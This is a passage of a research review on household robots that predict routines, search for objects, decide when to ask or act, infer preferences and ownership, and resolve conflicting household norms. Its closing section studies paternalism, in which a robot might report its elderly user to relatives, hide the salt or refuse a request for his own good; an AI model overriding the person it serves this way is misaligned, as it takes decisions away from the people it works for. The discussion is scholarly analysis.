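These scores come from replaying days on which no robot interfered. In a real home, a robot that moves the cereal bowl changes what the person does next, and then learns from a record that includes its own mistakes. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, tested this by using an LLM to simulate a person who could accept a move, undo it or take the object somewhere else. SLaTe-PRO's F1 fell from 0.634 to 0.216, and the F1 of STREAK, a more recent method, fell from 0.677 to 0.002.

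They also measured how much work the robot saved:

net saving = (moves the person was spared − moves the person made to undo the robot's) ÷ moves the person would have made alone

With STREAK, the person made about 2.6 times as many moves as without a robot, a net saving of −160%. The paper's own method, GAP, saved 17.7%, while a robot with perfect knowledge of roughly the next ten minutes could have saved 44.4%. GAP groups movements into goals such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast", learns the usual steps of each, and estimates which goal the person is pursuing. It also learns how early to act and which placements the person tends to accept. When the person undoes a placement, that is valuable evidence that they minded it, and GAP does not repeat it for a while.

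In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) worked from videos of a real morning routine at a desk. A vision-language model keeps a written memory of the phases of the routine, the cues for helping in each phase, and the events that end it. For example, an empty bowl is a cue to bring cereal before the meal and to clear up after it. Over five days, the time the system took to choose the right task fell from about five seconds to one, but it became worse than more cautious methods at recognising when to do nothing.

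### Is it cereal on Sunday?

Suppose a robot has watched 14 breakfasts. The person ate cereal on all 12 mornings from Monday to Saturday and on one of the two Sundays. If the day of the week makes no difference, the robot can pool all 14 mornings, 13 of them with cereal. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion, puts the chance of cereal between 69% and 99%. If Sundays are different, the robot can use only the two Sundays to predict the next one, and the interval runs from 9% to 91%, which is almost useless for prediction.

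The truth probably lies in between, and a robot can combine the two kinds of evidence by counting the other mornings as a few extra Sundays with cereal:

P(cereal on Sunday) = (1 + k) ÷ (2 + k)

If the 12 other mornings together count as much as two Sundays (k = 2), the answer is 75%. If they count as much as eight, it is 90%. Two weeks of data are not enough to determine k, so the robot's confidence depends largely on an assumption about how much Sundays resemble other days. Patel and Chernova's 2022 model includes this assumption implicitly. The longest cycle it uses to represent time is one day, so it treats ten o'clock on Sunday the same as ten o'clock on Tuesday.

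The person's breakfast habits could change before the robot has collected better evidence. Even if the person had cereal every Sunday, the robot would need 35 Sundays, or eight months, before the lower end of the interval reached 90%.

### When to personalise a search

A robot looking for an object faces a similar choice between general and personal knowledge. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) base the choice on placement rigidity, or how consistently people keep an object in one place. They asked 200 online participants where they keep 15 common objects and how fixed each place is, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets were rigid, while phones, water bottles and notebooks were the least rigid.

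The robot mixes two sets of room probabilities according to an object's rigidity, ρ:

P(room) = α × P_personal(room) + (1 − α) × P_general(room)

α = (4.3 − ρ) ÷ (4.3 − 3.8), kept between 0 and 1

The robot uses only general knowledge at scores of 4.3 or above, and only personal knowledge at 3.8 or below. Suppose a mug scores 4.05, which makes α 0.5. If the probability that the mug is in the kitchen is 0.7 based on general knowledge and 0.3 based on personal knowledge, the robot uses the average, 0.5.

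The system's "personal" knowledge came from scores on a ten-item personality questionnaire, not from watching anyone's home. Too few records of real homes exist for training, so Li and colleagues tuned an LLM on the survey answers and had it generate two-week histories of objects moving around simulated homes. In the simulations, personal knowledge raised the accuracy of the first room guess from 47.8% to 61.0% for the least rigid objects. It raised accuracy by about two points for moderately rigid objects and lowered it by 0.4 points for the most rigid.

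The human judgements were less favourable. In blind comparisons, leaving out ties, participants preferred the personalised prediction 36.3% of the time for the least rigid objects and 28.4% for the most rigid. Personalising was more useful for things that move around, but people still usually preferred the general prediction. The 13-point gain may be inflated, since the simulated residents' behaviour was generated from personality scores. The switching rule also added little, reducing the estimated search effort by 7.8%, compared with 7.3% for always personalising.

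A robot can learn from its own searches. In Chikhalikar, Ravankar and colleagues' *Enhancing Object Search in Indoor Spaces via Personalized Object-factored Ontologies* (2025), a robot toured real rooms repeatedly. Each time it found an object, it raised its estimate of how likely that object was to be in that place. It learned, for example, that a laptop was usually in the study but a phone was as likely to be in the living room as in the study. The researchers moved the objects between rounds according to fixed probabilities, so the robot never had to adapt to a resident whose habits changed.

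### What people do and what they want

People do not always want what they routinely do. One simulated person in Patel and Chernova's 2022 data tends to skip lunch and keep working. A robot that learned this pattern would not make lunch, although the person might want it. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) asked ten real families which routines a robot could support. Seven chose limits on children's fun activities, such as television and video games. A robot that predicted these children's habits and helped with them would fetch the tablet, even though the parents wanted help limiting its use.

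Routines also break. Eight of the homes had a reminder robot for four days. In that time, a daughter in one family fell ill, which changed her mornings and bedtimes. Another family ate dinner on the patio for several nights, where the robot could not easily remind them about phones at the table. A guest may use the kitchen at hours when no resident does. If a robot has watched a couple for years and one of them dies, it might keep setting out two cups at eight, following the routine it recorded. The widow may find that unbearable, or she may want it to continue.

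In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated homes in which a resident fell ill, recovered, and later fell ill again. The robot had to find objects without being told about the illness. With a simple rule of searching the rooms where an object had been seen, starting with the most recent, the robot chose the right room first 82.1% of the time. LLMs that kept only written summaries did so 76% to 77% of the time. An LLM with access to the raw sightings reached about 85%, which was not reliably better than the simple rule.

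The difference mattered when the illness returned. For objects that changed rooms, the simple rule's accuracy fell by 59 points on the first day of the first illness and by 31 on the first day of the second. The accuracy of one summary method fell by 51 points and then 48. Only three households went through both illnesses, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A possible cause is that none of the 426 notes recording where things went during the illness mentioned that anyone was sick. When the researchers told the LLM that a resident was ill, it named the right rooms for 47 of 59 questions the next day, but in seven of eight runs it later deleted the illness from its notes.

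One sentence from a person can therefore teach a robot more than days of observation, if the robot remembers it. All these methods also depend on watching people closely, often for weeks, which intrudes on their privacy even when the predictions are good.

### Interrupting and staying out

A robot can predict a routine correctly and still act at a bad moment. The families in Xu and colleagues' study wanted reminders to come within a short time window, even for a ten o'clock bedtime, because a reminder set for an exact time could be irrelevant or miss the right moment. In one home, the robot reminded a boy about his screen time while he was reading a book with a friend.

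It is hard to tell whether people object to a robot taking the initiative or only to its timing. In *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026), some families reacted badly when a robot started an interaction in a laboratory, and one participant called it "kind of an interruption". The robot followed a standard script, so the study could not separate the two explanations, but the comments suggested that timing was at least part of the problem. Families also differed widely in how much interruption they tolerated. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) asked its 32 volunteers for separate ratings of needless interruptions, badly timed interruptions and invasions of personal space, which could help distinguish these complaints.

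Simulated people are an uncertain guide to good timing. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) simulated an earlier one-week home study of when people would agree to talk with a smart speaker. The simulated people agreed at different rates from the real ones, though the rates were closer during activities that need concentration, such as studying. This mismatch is also a reason for caution about GAP's results, because an LLM played the person who accepted or undid its moves.

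One household rule in the *LUDIUS* benchmark requires the robot to knock and get permission before it enters a closed private room. The benchmark also tests whether a robot steps in without being asked. It should stay out when nothing is wrong, check when an event is unclear, and prevent harm when someone is about to make a dangerous mistake. A warning is not enough if the harm still happens. Not everyone wants the same rule for entering a room, though. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), some residents were content for a robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask and wait for an answer.

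## When should a robot ask, act or leave a thing alone?

Even a robot that predicts placements and routines well will sometimes be unsure what to do with an object. It can then act on its best guess, ask somebody, or leave the object where it is. Each choice has an expected cost:

acting = (1 − p) × E

asking = Q

leaving = L

Here p is the probability that the guess is right, and E, Q and L are the minutes of people's time lost to an error, to a question and to leaving the object. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that somebody has finished with a cup on the dining table, and equally sure that the letter beside it is rubbish. The table lists the minutes lost in each case, assuming that an answer settles the matter.

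| Situation | Act | Ask | Leave | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in the evening (E = 3) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | Act |
| Letter in the evening (E = 120) | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | Ask |
| Letter at midnight (E = 120) | 12 | 5 | 1 | Leave |

The robot is equally confident in all three rows, but losing the letter would be much worse than losing the cup, so it should move the cup and ask about the letter. At midnight, asking would wake someone and the letter can wait, so the robot should leave it until morning.

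Acting is better than asking when p is above 1 − Q ÷ E. In the evening, this threshold is 83% for the cup and 99.6% for the letter. A robot that uses one threshold for every object will either ask about cups too often or throw away letters when it should have asked.

How much trouble each choice causes also depends on how long the decision lasts. If the letter lies on the table for a fortnight and takes up a minute of someone's time each evening, a question on the first evening would have been much less trouble. An answer such as "never throw away post" also covers every later letter.

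If the robot acts on an answer that is wrong with probability r, the expected loss from asking is Q + r × E. For the letter, even a 1% error rate raises this loss to 1.7 minutes, more than the loss from leaving it alone. So the robot should ask the father, who owns the letter, or leave it alone.

### How sure is the robot?

A robot can sometimes estimate p by counting. If people threw away 18 of the last 20 letters that sat on the table for a week, p is about 0.9 for the next one. Without such a record, a planner built on an LLM can use the probabilities the model assigns to different actions. But these can be far too high. Perhaps only 70% of the guesses that a model rates at 90% are right. AI models also don't reliably ask permission unprompted, so the robot needs a separate rule for when to ask.

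Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built such a rule with conformal prediction. This statistical method uses past cases to turn a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Their system works as follows:

1. The LLM receives a description of the scene and an instruction, such as "place the bowl in the microwave". It writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
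2. The LLM answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The system records the probability it gives each one.
3. Before the robot starts work, people mark the right option in 400 past cases. For each case, the system calculates 1 minus the score that the LLM gave to the right option, so a high number means that the LLM did badly.
4. The system sorts these 400 numbers. For a target of 85%, it takes the 341st smallest, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341.
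5. If that number is 0.7, the system keeps every option with a score of at least 0.3 in new cases.
6. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If the scores are 0.80 and 0.12, it puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

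The method works because a new case from the same mix of situations is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of 401 cases, so the chance that its right option passes the threshold is at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues set a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular 400 cases they collected. For tasks with several steps, they score each sequence by its lowest-scoring step.

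None of this requires the LLM's scores to be accurate. A worse model just leads to a lower threshold, larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced the LLM in their kitchen task with GPT-3.5, the system still met its target, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

In an office kitchen, a mobile manipulator completed 51% of its tasks when it always acted on its best guess, and 76% when it could ask. A simpler method, which added options until their scores reached a fixed total, succeeded about as often but asked in 81% of trials. When a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, help raised its success rate from 38% to 74%, but the arm asked at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers made many of these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in a home might ask less often.

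The guarantee covers only the choice of action. In the kitchen, the robot chose correctly in 87% of trials but finished the task in 76%, since the gripper can fail to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also assumes that the scene description is right and that people answer truthfully. It no longer applies if the camera misses the pill bottle, or if a new baby changes what the family leaves on the table.

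Even when the guarantee applies, it covers only the average across all cases. With 90 cups and ten letters, a robot could handle every cup correctly, throw away every letter, and still beat its 85% target. Calibrating separately for letters, with a stricter target, would fix this. Acting on a letter is better than asking only if the risk of error is below 1 in 240, and a guarantee that strict requires at least 239 past letters. With fewer, every option stays in the set and the robot always asks. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step cases in an hour and a half, but a family would first have to receive 239 letters.

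### Leaving things where they are

Most tidying systems are designed as if every object they pick up has somewhere to go. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, also let their system leave an object unplaced. They call this abstention, but the term refers to objects the user does not want in the arrangement, not to cases where the robot is too unsure to act. When their system is unsure, it consults an LLM instead of a person.

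The APOLLO system trains a small model on five earlier room arrangements by the same user. For each new object, the model gives a probability for every surface and for "unplaced". If the top two probabilities are nearly equal, an LLM decides.

To test it, Collin and Ayub had another LLM play 30 users with ten styles of organising, such as keeping as much as possible on show or rejecting most objects. These users arranged items from a 581-object catalogue in 150 simulated rooms. The table shows the share of objects that each system got right, averaged across the ten styles.

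| System | All objects | Objects that belonged somewhere | Objects to leave unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Personal model alone | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO (both) | 39% | 25% | 47% |

The LLM was best at finding places for objects but worst at recognising when to leave them alone. On average across the ten styles, about 30% of the objects should have stayed unplaced, so a robot that never moved anything would have scored roughly 30% overall, more than the LLM did.

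APOLLO sent 57% of the objects to the LLM. This improved its placements but made it more likely to put away things the user wanted left out. A general model can therefore be a poor substitute for asking the user. In the most complex rooms, APOLLO recognised only 38% of the objects it should have left.

When the researchers put two of ten visible objects in the wrong place, the LLM's overall accuracy fell by only 1.4 points and APOLLO's by half a point. But an LLM supplied all the preferences, and to balance the data, the researchers discarded 60% of the objects it had left unplaced. The study therefore cannot show how often real people want things left alone.

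### Choosing a good question

A robot that asks should choose a question whose answer could change what it does. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, developed a way to do this for putting groceries in a fridge. The user demonstrates the task twice, and an LLM writes five different preferences that would explain both demonstrations. It then drafts 20 yes-or-no questions and estimates how a person with each preference would answer them. The system picks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, measuring uncertainty in bits:

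uncertainty = −Σ P(preference) × log₂ P(preference)

If five preferences are equally likely, the robot's uncertainty is 2.32 bits. Suppose the fruit goes on the top shelf in three of them and elsewhere in the other two, and the milk goes in the door in only one. Asking about the fruit would remove 0.97 bits on average, and asking about the milk 0.72, so the robot asks about the fruit. It stops asking once it has a plan that would do nearly as well as any other under the preferences that are still likely. If those preferences differ only in where the vegetables go and the shopping bag contains only drinks, the robot has no reason to ask.

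In 100 test cases, APRICOT asked 2.15 questions on average and found the right preference 58% of the time. TidyBot's method, which summarises the examples without asking anything, found it 35% of the time. When an LLM ran the whole conversation, it asked more than three times as many questions as APRICOT but found the right preference only 39% of the time. Asking more questions therefore doesn't help much if they are badly chosen. An LLM played the users in these tests, so the answers were probably more consistent than real people's would be.

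Yes-or-no questions work less well when people are still making up their minds. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the user talk freely and change goals along the way. An LLM proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation, compares them in pairs, and drops the unlikely ones. A set that wins α comparisons and loses β gets the score α ÷ (α + β).

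Ma and colleagues allowed up to 30 rounds per task, whereas APRICOT needed about two questions. In tests that included a simulated household robot, at least one version of the method matched or beat agents that worked from the conversation or a summary of it. The improvement was larger for the household robot than for grocery shopping. LLMs again played the users and also judged the results.

In a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing pairs found the right answer whenever it was among the candidates. When the LLM had to write the candidates itself, the method was right only a third of the time, no better than simpler methods. APRICOT has the same weakness, since it assumes that one of its five preferences is right. If the father leaves a letter by his plate as a reminder to phone the bank, and that explanation is not on the robot's list, even well-chosen questions about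 the others will not help much.

Simulated users also don't get annoyed. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, tested questions on real people, using smart glasses that share the wearer's view with a robot. The system identifies an object that the wearer is handling and lists what a robot would need to know to help with it later. It removes anything it has already learned, then scores each remaining gap:

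value of asking = relevance to the current activity × usefulness for later help

Both factors range from 0 to 2. If someone is drinking from a cup, the system might ask what they usually drink from it. If every gap scores zero, the system asks nothing.

In a laboratory arranged like a home, eighteen volunteers aged 19 to 33 tidied five objects in each of three rounds. In one round, they chose what to teach the robot. In the others, the robot asked up to three questions per object, during the tidying or afterwards.

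People found it more of a burden to work out what the robot still needed to know when they led the teaching (4.67 on a scale from 1 to 7) than when the robot asked questions during the task (2.72) or afterwards (2.87). Questions during the task also required less recall of what they had been doing than questions afterwards (3.56 against 5.33). Questions during the task seemed to interrupt people more, but the evidence for this was weak. Overall workload was about the same in all three rounds. Eleven of the 18 people liked questions during the task best, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to lead.

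So asking spared people one kind of work but did not make the whole exercise easier. The study did not test whether the answers improved the robot's later help. Some participants also complained about how the system asked. One had moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. Another disliked hearing only that the robot had remembered the answer, and wanted to know what it had remembered.

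### What an intact vase reveals

A robot can learn some of what people want without asking, because they have already shaped the room it sees. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Its instructions mention only the door on the far side. If someone has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, that person probably took care not to break it.

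Suppose a person who did not care about the vase would break it on one crossing in ten, and a person who did care on one in a thousand. The vase would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of surviving 20 crossings by the careless person and a 98% chance (0.999²⁰) of surviving 20 by the careful one. Finding it intact after 20 crossings therefore raises the odds that the person cares about it about eightfold. A jigsaw that has survived three family meals on the dining table is similar evidence that people are eating around it on purpose.

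Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that searches for the preferences that best explain the room:

P(room now | preferences) = Σ P(history | preferences), over all histories that end in the room as it is now

The algorithm sums over all the ways the person could have acted before the robot arrived. It assumes that people usually choose actions that serve their preferences, and that they do so more reliably when more is at stake. It then combines the inferred preferences with the robot's instructions, so the robot heads for the door but walks around the vase.

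The inference can distinguish things people protect from things that merely happen to be in a certain state. In a simulated room with a moving toy train, a robot that avoided all change broke the train to keep it in the same position. The new algorithm left the train running, because the train's position did not help explain anyone's behaviour. In another test, the algorithm inferred from two apples in a basket that the robot should pick more. Shah and colleagues question whether a robot should take on tasks like that, since it might do them instead of the one it was given.

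A robot running the algorithm broke a vase that stood far from the person's usual route. The person could never have knocked it over, so the intact vase was no evidence that the person cared about it. When the robot did not know where the person had started, it considered routes that would have put the vase at risk, and so it avoided the vase. In a home, a robot could make the same mistake with an heirloom on a high shelf that nobody else ever reaches.

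The tests took place in small grid worlds, and the algorithm needs information that a household robot would not have: how the room changes by itself, which features might matter, and roughly how long people have been acting there. If the algorithm overestimates that time, it still learns what to avoid but gets worse at inferring what people want done. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced some of the hand-built parts with learned models and reproduced skills from a single snapshot, but only in simulated movement tasks.

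A letter may have stayed on the table for a month because everyone chose to leave it there or because no one paid attention to it. So the state of a room gives a robot a better reason to leave an object alone than to decide where it should go.

### Whose is it?

How much harm a mistake does often depends on who owns the object, which a robot cannot tell from a camera image. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, gave a Baxter robot a probability for each possible owner of each object, along with rules about what it may do with people's belongings. When someone stops the robot from throwing an object away by saying "that's mine", it learns that the person owns the object and that this is why it may not throw it away.

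The robot can also work backwards from a prohibition:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) ÷ P(forbidden)

Suppose a robot estimates a 30% chance that a mug belongs to someone, and its rules forbid throwing away owned things. If people would stop it from throwing away 20% of unowned things for other reasons, the probability that it may not throw away the mug is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44. Once someone stops it, the probability that the mug has an owner rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.44, or 68%.

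The system predicts who owns an object that nobody has claimed from its position, its colour and how recently each person handled it. In a simulation with three people and 20 blocks, it learned who owned half the blocks and then predicted the owners of the rest with about 90% accuracy. When it had to throw away everything except people's belongings while learning from corrections, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, whereas a robot that did not track ownership would have made 15. The blocks were an easy case, though, because each person's blocks lay close together and their owners handled them 100 times as often as other people did.

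When people borrow things, who last used an object is a poor guide to who owns it. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, therefore gave an LLM a week of simulated usage records for 34 objects, along with each person's role and job. Their system uses conformal prediction to keep a set of plausible owners and asks when it is too unsure. It identified the exact set of owners for 98.8% of objects. In one case it attributed the son's cup to his mother because its guesses about different objects had reinforced each other. Roles could also mislead it. Knowing that the father works in an office helps the system identify his laptop, but could also lead it to attribute his wife's laptop to him.

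The guarantee is weaker for shared objects. The calculation considers only the true owner with the highest score, so the set is likely to contain at least one owner but may leave out others. A robot might then get permission from only one of two sisters to give away a coat they share.

The robot in *COOL* (2026) doesn't ask questions. It watches who handles what over a long period, and goes to look again when its records are old or incomplete. In an office, this helped it find people's belongings, including ones that had been moved or looked alike. Finding the wrong mug does little harm, however, and the system does not yet pick anything up or hand it over.

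### Burden and habitual consent

Questions that are each sensible can still add up to a burden. If a household robot did 15 tasks a day and asked about two-thirds of them, as Ren and colleagues' robot did in the kitchen, the family would answer ten questions a day. At half a minute each, that is about 30 hours a year. Hu and colleagues' volunteers coped with up to 15 questions in a round, but they had come to a laboratory for an hour to teach a robot.

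People who answer the same kind of question every day may also start saying yes without thinking, though none of these studies followed people for long enough to measure this. Suppose the father says yes to 95% of the letters he has finished with and, from habit, to 60% of those he still needs. If the robot was 90% sure that a letter was rubbish, his yes raises that only to 93%. Throwing the letter away still carries an expected loss of about eight minutes, compared with one minute for leaving it. A habitual yes should therefore not be enough for a robot to do something it cannot undo.

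Who gives the answer also matters. In one of Tan and colleagues' demonstrations, a second person told the robot to throw away an object the robot believed was the first person's. The robot refused and apologised. When the second person claimed to be the sole owner, the robot threw the object away.

The objection is a good reason to ask less often, but not to stop asking. Robots can save their questions for when a mistake would be serious, and ask for rules that cover many objects. "Where should this letter go?" takes more effort to answer than "Shall I throw this away?", but nobody can answer it with an automatic yes. The robot can also repeat the answer back so that people can catch mistakes. One participant in Hu and colleagues' study wanted a way to pause the questions when busy.

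A robot can also choose an action that is easier to undo. If it puts letters it is unsure about in a tray, a mistake might lead to four minutes of searching instead of two hours of phone calls. At 90% confidence, the expected loss of time is 0.4 minutes, slightly less than from asking. But the father who left a letter by his plate as a reminder won't see it in the tray, so this works only if he knows about the tray and doesn't mind the robot moving his post.

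## Which rule, and whose rule, should win in a conflict?

A robot can learn what one person wants by asking a well-chosen question, but that doesn't settle a conflict. If smoke is coming from under the bathroom door while somebody is in the bath, the rule about knocking conflicts with keeping that person safe. A daughter and her father may want opposite things done with the same pair of shoes. And the person a robot serves may want something that could hurt them.

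### Ten norms in two countries

For *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019), Li, Milani and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China what a household robot should do when norms conflict. The study started from ten general norms. RobotValues, a later test of AI models, uses the same ten.

| Norm | What it asks of the robot |
|---|---|
| Safety | Protect people from danger |
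| Consideration | Take account of people's feelings |
| Privacy | Protect people's privacy |
| Security | Keep sensitive information secure |
| Efficiency | Finish the task efficiently |
| Compliance | Obey social rules |
| Command | Follow the owner's commands |
| Accommodation | Adapt to what people are doing |
| Honesty | Tell the truth |
| Loyalty | Serve the owner's interests |

Each participant read 15 scenarios with two or three options apiece, 39 options in all, and each option put one norm first. They rated every option separately from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could approve of two conflicting options. The researchers also varied details at random, so in the bathroom scenario, for example, some people read about a fire and others about a burst pipe. The paper gives results for six scenarios, and the table shows average ratings for five of them.

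| Situation | Option | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency while you are in the bathroom | Enter at once | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Someone approaches on the wrong side of the hallway | Keep to the right | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| | Move aside to accommodate them | 5.61 | 4.64 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing, out of table manners | 1.66 | 4.21 |
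| Someone wants an opinion on an outfit | Answer honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answer tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| Payment details are missing from a grocery order | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look them up in past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 |

In the bathroom emergency, Americans preferred the robot to enter at once, while Chinese participants slightly preferred it to knock. People were more willing to let the robot enter for a fire than for a burst pipe. In the hallway, both groups wanted the robot to give way, especially to someone elderly or disabled, though Americans felt this more strongly. In the allergy case, the most popular option in both countries was telling only the host, which the table leaves out.

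In the sixth scenario, a robot had witnessed an accident, and its evidence might count against its owner. Participants preferred the robot to give evidence only when the owner told it to (5.40), over always telling the truth (4.71) or speaking up only when that helped the owner (3.95).

Li and colleagues link the bathroom and hallway results to a theory that China is a "tight" culture, with strong norms and firm penalties for breaking them, and the United States a "loose" one. They have another explanation for the biggest difference in the table. Chinese participants may have cared just as much about the guest's safety but seen less danger, because food allergies are less common in Asia and people there take them less seriously. If so, it would be a mistake to program robots in China to keep quiet about allergies, because a Chinese family with an allergic child knows the danger well.

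The American participants were also about ten years older than the Chinese participants on average (40.6 against 30.9), and more of them were men (49% against 36%). The reported comparisons between countries do not adjust for either difference, so some of the gap could be due to age or sex. Participants in both groups filled in online surveys for a dollar, and few people who do that are likely to be in their eighties.

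People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. In seven of the ten rows, the Chinese average is closer than the American one to the midpoint of 4, which might only mean that Chinese participants avoided extreme answers. That habit could narrow the gap between two options but not reverse their order. The reversals in the bathroom and outfit scenarios are therefore better evidence of a real difference than the grocery ratings, where participants in both countries preferred the same option.

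A robot can infer little about one family from even a real difference between countries. Nationality accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings for entering the bathroom at once. If the ratings are treated as bell curves, a randomly chosen American would rate that option higher than a randomly chosen Chinese participant would only about 61% of the time. Nationality accounted for 39% of the variation in ratings for doing nothing about the allergy, but that is the case where beliefs about danger probably differed. *StARS* (2026) also warns that a robot model trained on averaged ratings may hide real disagreement between people.

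The survey probably makes some conflicts look sharper than they are. No option had the robot knock while opening the bathroom door, which might satisfy most people in both countries. The options also included reasons for the robot's actions. In the hallway, two of the three described the same movement to the left, one to keep the person safe and the other to accommodate them. The ratings therefore reflect what people thought of the reason as well as the movement.

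People's expectations of a robot can also differ from how they judge it afterwards. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared how Americans and Japanese judged a robot or a repairman who could divert a runaway mine train, killing one miner to save four. The two groups differed somewhat on what the robot should do, but both blamed a robot more than a human for failing to act. An earlier Japanese study had not found this pattern, but its methods differed too much from those of the American studies for a clear comparison, so Komatsu and colleagues matched the wording and procedure closely. A mine disaster is very different from an emergency in a bathroom, but the result suggests that people might have little sympathy for a robot that stood knocking while someone was hurt, even if they had wanted it to knock.

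### Two people, one pair of shoes

When someone buys and sets up a robot, other people in the home usually have to live with it too. *Understanding Social Appropriateness Perceptions in Secondary Users of Domestic Robots* (2026) reports a design workshop with 90 students in Mexico about secondary users, who use a robot every day but do not own it. The students' judgements of what was appropriate depended on the situation, people's roles and relationships, and each person's own boundaries. Behaviour that suits a secondary user may therefore not suit the primary user.

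The study recommends that designers treat appropriateness as a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. For example, a teenager may not mind a robot bringing clean laundry into her room while she is out, but may mind a little while she is studying and a great deal when a friend is visiting. Her mother, who bought the robot, may see no problem at any of these times. A single rule on whether the robot may enter would often be wrong for one of them. The workshop participants were all students, so the study cannot show how grandparents or paid carers would judge these situations.

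Chen and Chou (2026) interviewed older adults, relatives and care workers in Taiwan for *Integrated Home Service Robots for Ageing in Place*. All three groups valued reminders, health monitoring and safety alerts, but for different reasons. Relatives wanted reassurance while away from home. Care workers wanted a robot that fitted into their work and detected trouble early. One described an older person who usually answered the door but one day did not, and turned out to have fallen. The older adults cared most about staying in control of their lives, and one worried that a robot moving around the home would be dangerous.

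Chen and Chou completed 30 interviews but based the paper on six, choosing one supporter and one sceptic from each group. The six interviews show what people in these positions can disagree about, but not how often they disagree.

Suppose the woman in the dining table example wants the hall kept clear, while her father wants his shoes by the front door, where he can reach them without bending into a cupboard. Each rates three arrangements from 1 to 7.

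| Arrangement | Daughter | Father | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where he took them off | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| In the cupboard | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| By the door, against the wall | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

The third arrangement has the best average score and also the highest score from the less satisfied person. A robot that only chooses between her rule and his will miss it. To find it, the robot has to learn their reasons. She wants room to walk, and he wants shoes within reach.

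If the hall is too narrow for the third arrangement, the first two tie, and averaging gives no answer. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since the cupboard would win by 4.5 to 4 if the daughter lowered her rating of his arrangement from 2 to 1. The ratings might not be comparable either, because her 7 could come from a mild liking for tidiness and his from a bad back.

Ownership settles only part of the dispute, because he owns the shoes but shares the hall. The Care-O-bot, a research robot that carries things and gives reminders, can give its user's orders more weight than a visitor's, but that doesn't resolve this conflict because the daughter is not a visitor. Until the two agree, it seems best for the robot to leave the shoes by the door and tell both of them about the conflict. If it followed whoever spoke last without telling them, it would move the shoes back and forth, and the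 two might blame each other.

People who discussed similar disputes also looked first for an agreement. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups of older people, informal carers such as relatives, and paid carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Older people tended to suggest compromise, informal carers persuasion, and paid carers negotiation. If no agreement was possible, older participants usually thought the older person's wishes should prevail, while paid carers were less willing to give way. Many participants doubted that a robot could negotiate and wanted a person to do it. The robot's job in the hall may therefore be to get the daughter and her father talking.

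The daughter might also be worried about safety. If she is afraid that her son will trip over the shoes, her father's preference has to give way to some extent, because someone else could be hurt. If she is afraid that her father will trip, she is asking the robot to overrule him for his own good.

### May a robot overrule the person it serves?

Philosophers call this paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin defines as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's good. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, uses the example of a robot that knows its user should avoid salt. Suppose the father asks such a robot for the salt. It could remind him of the doctor's advice and then bring the salt. It could try to persuade him not to have any, perhaps by suggesting pepper or repeating the advice. It could also report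 him to his daughter or a nurse, or hide the salt so that he can't have any.

These acts interfere with him to different degrees. A reminder leaves the decision to him, while persuasion puts some pressure on him. A report lets him have his salt but may lead his daughter to lecture him, and prevention takes the decision away. Refusing to fetch the salt is harder to rank, because it only inconveniences him if he can walk to the kitchen but has the same effect as hiding the salt if he can't get out of his chair.

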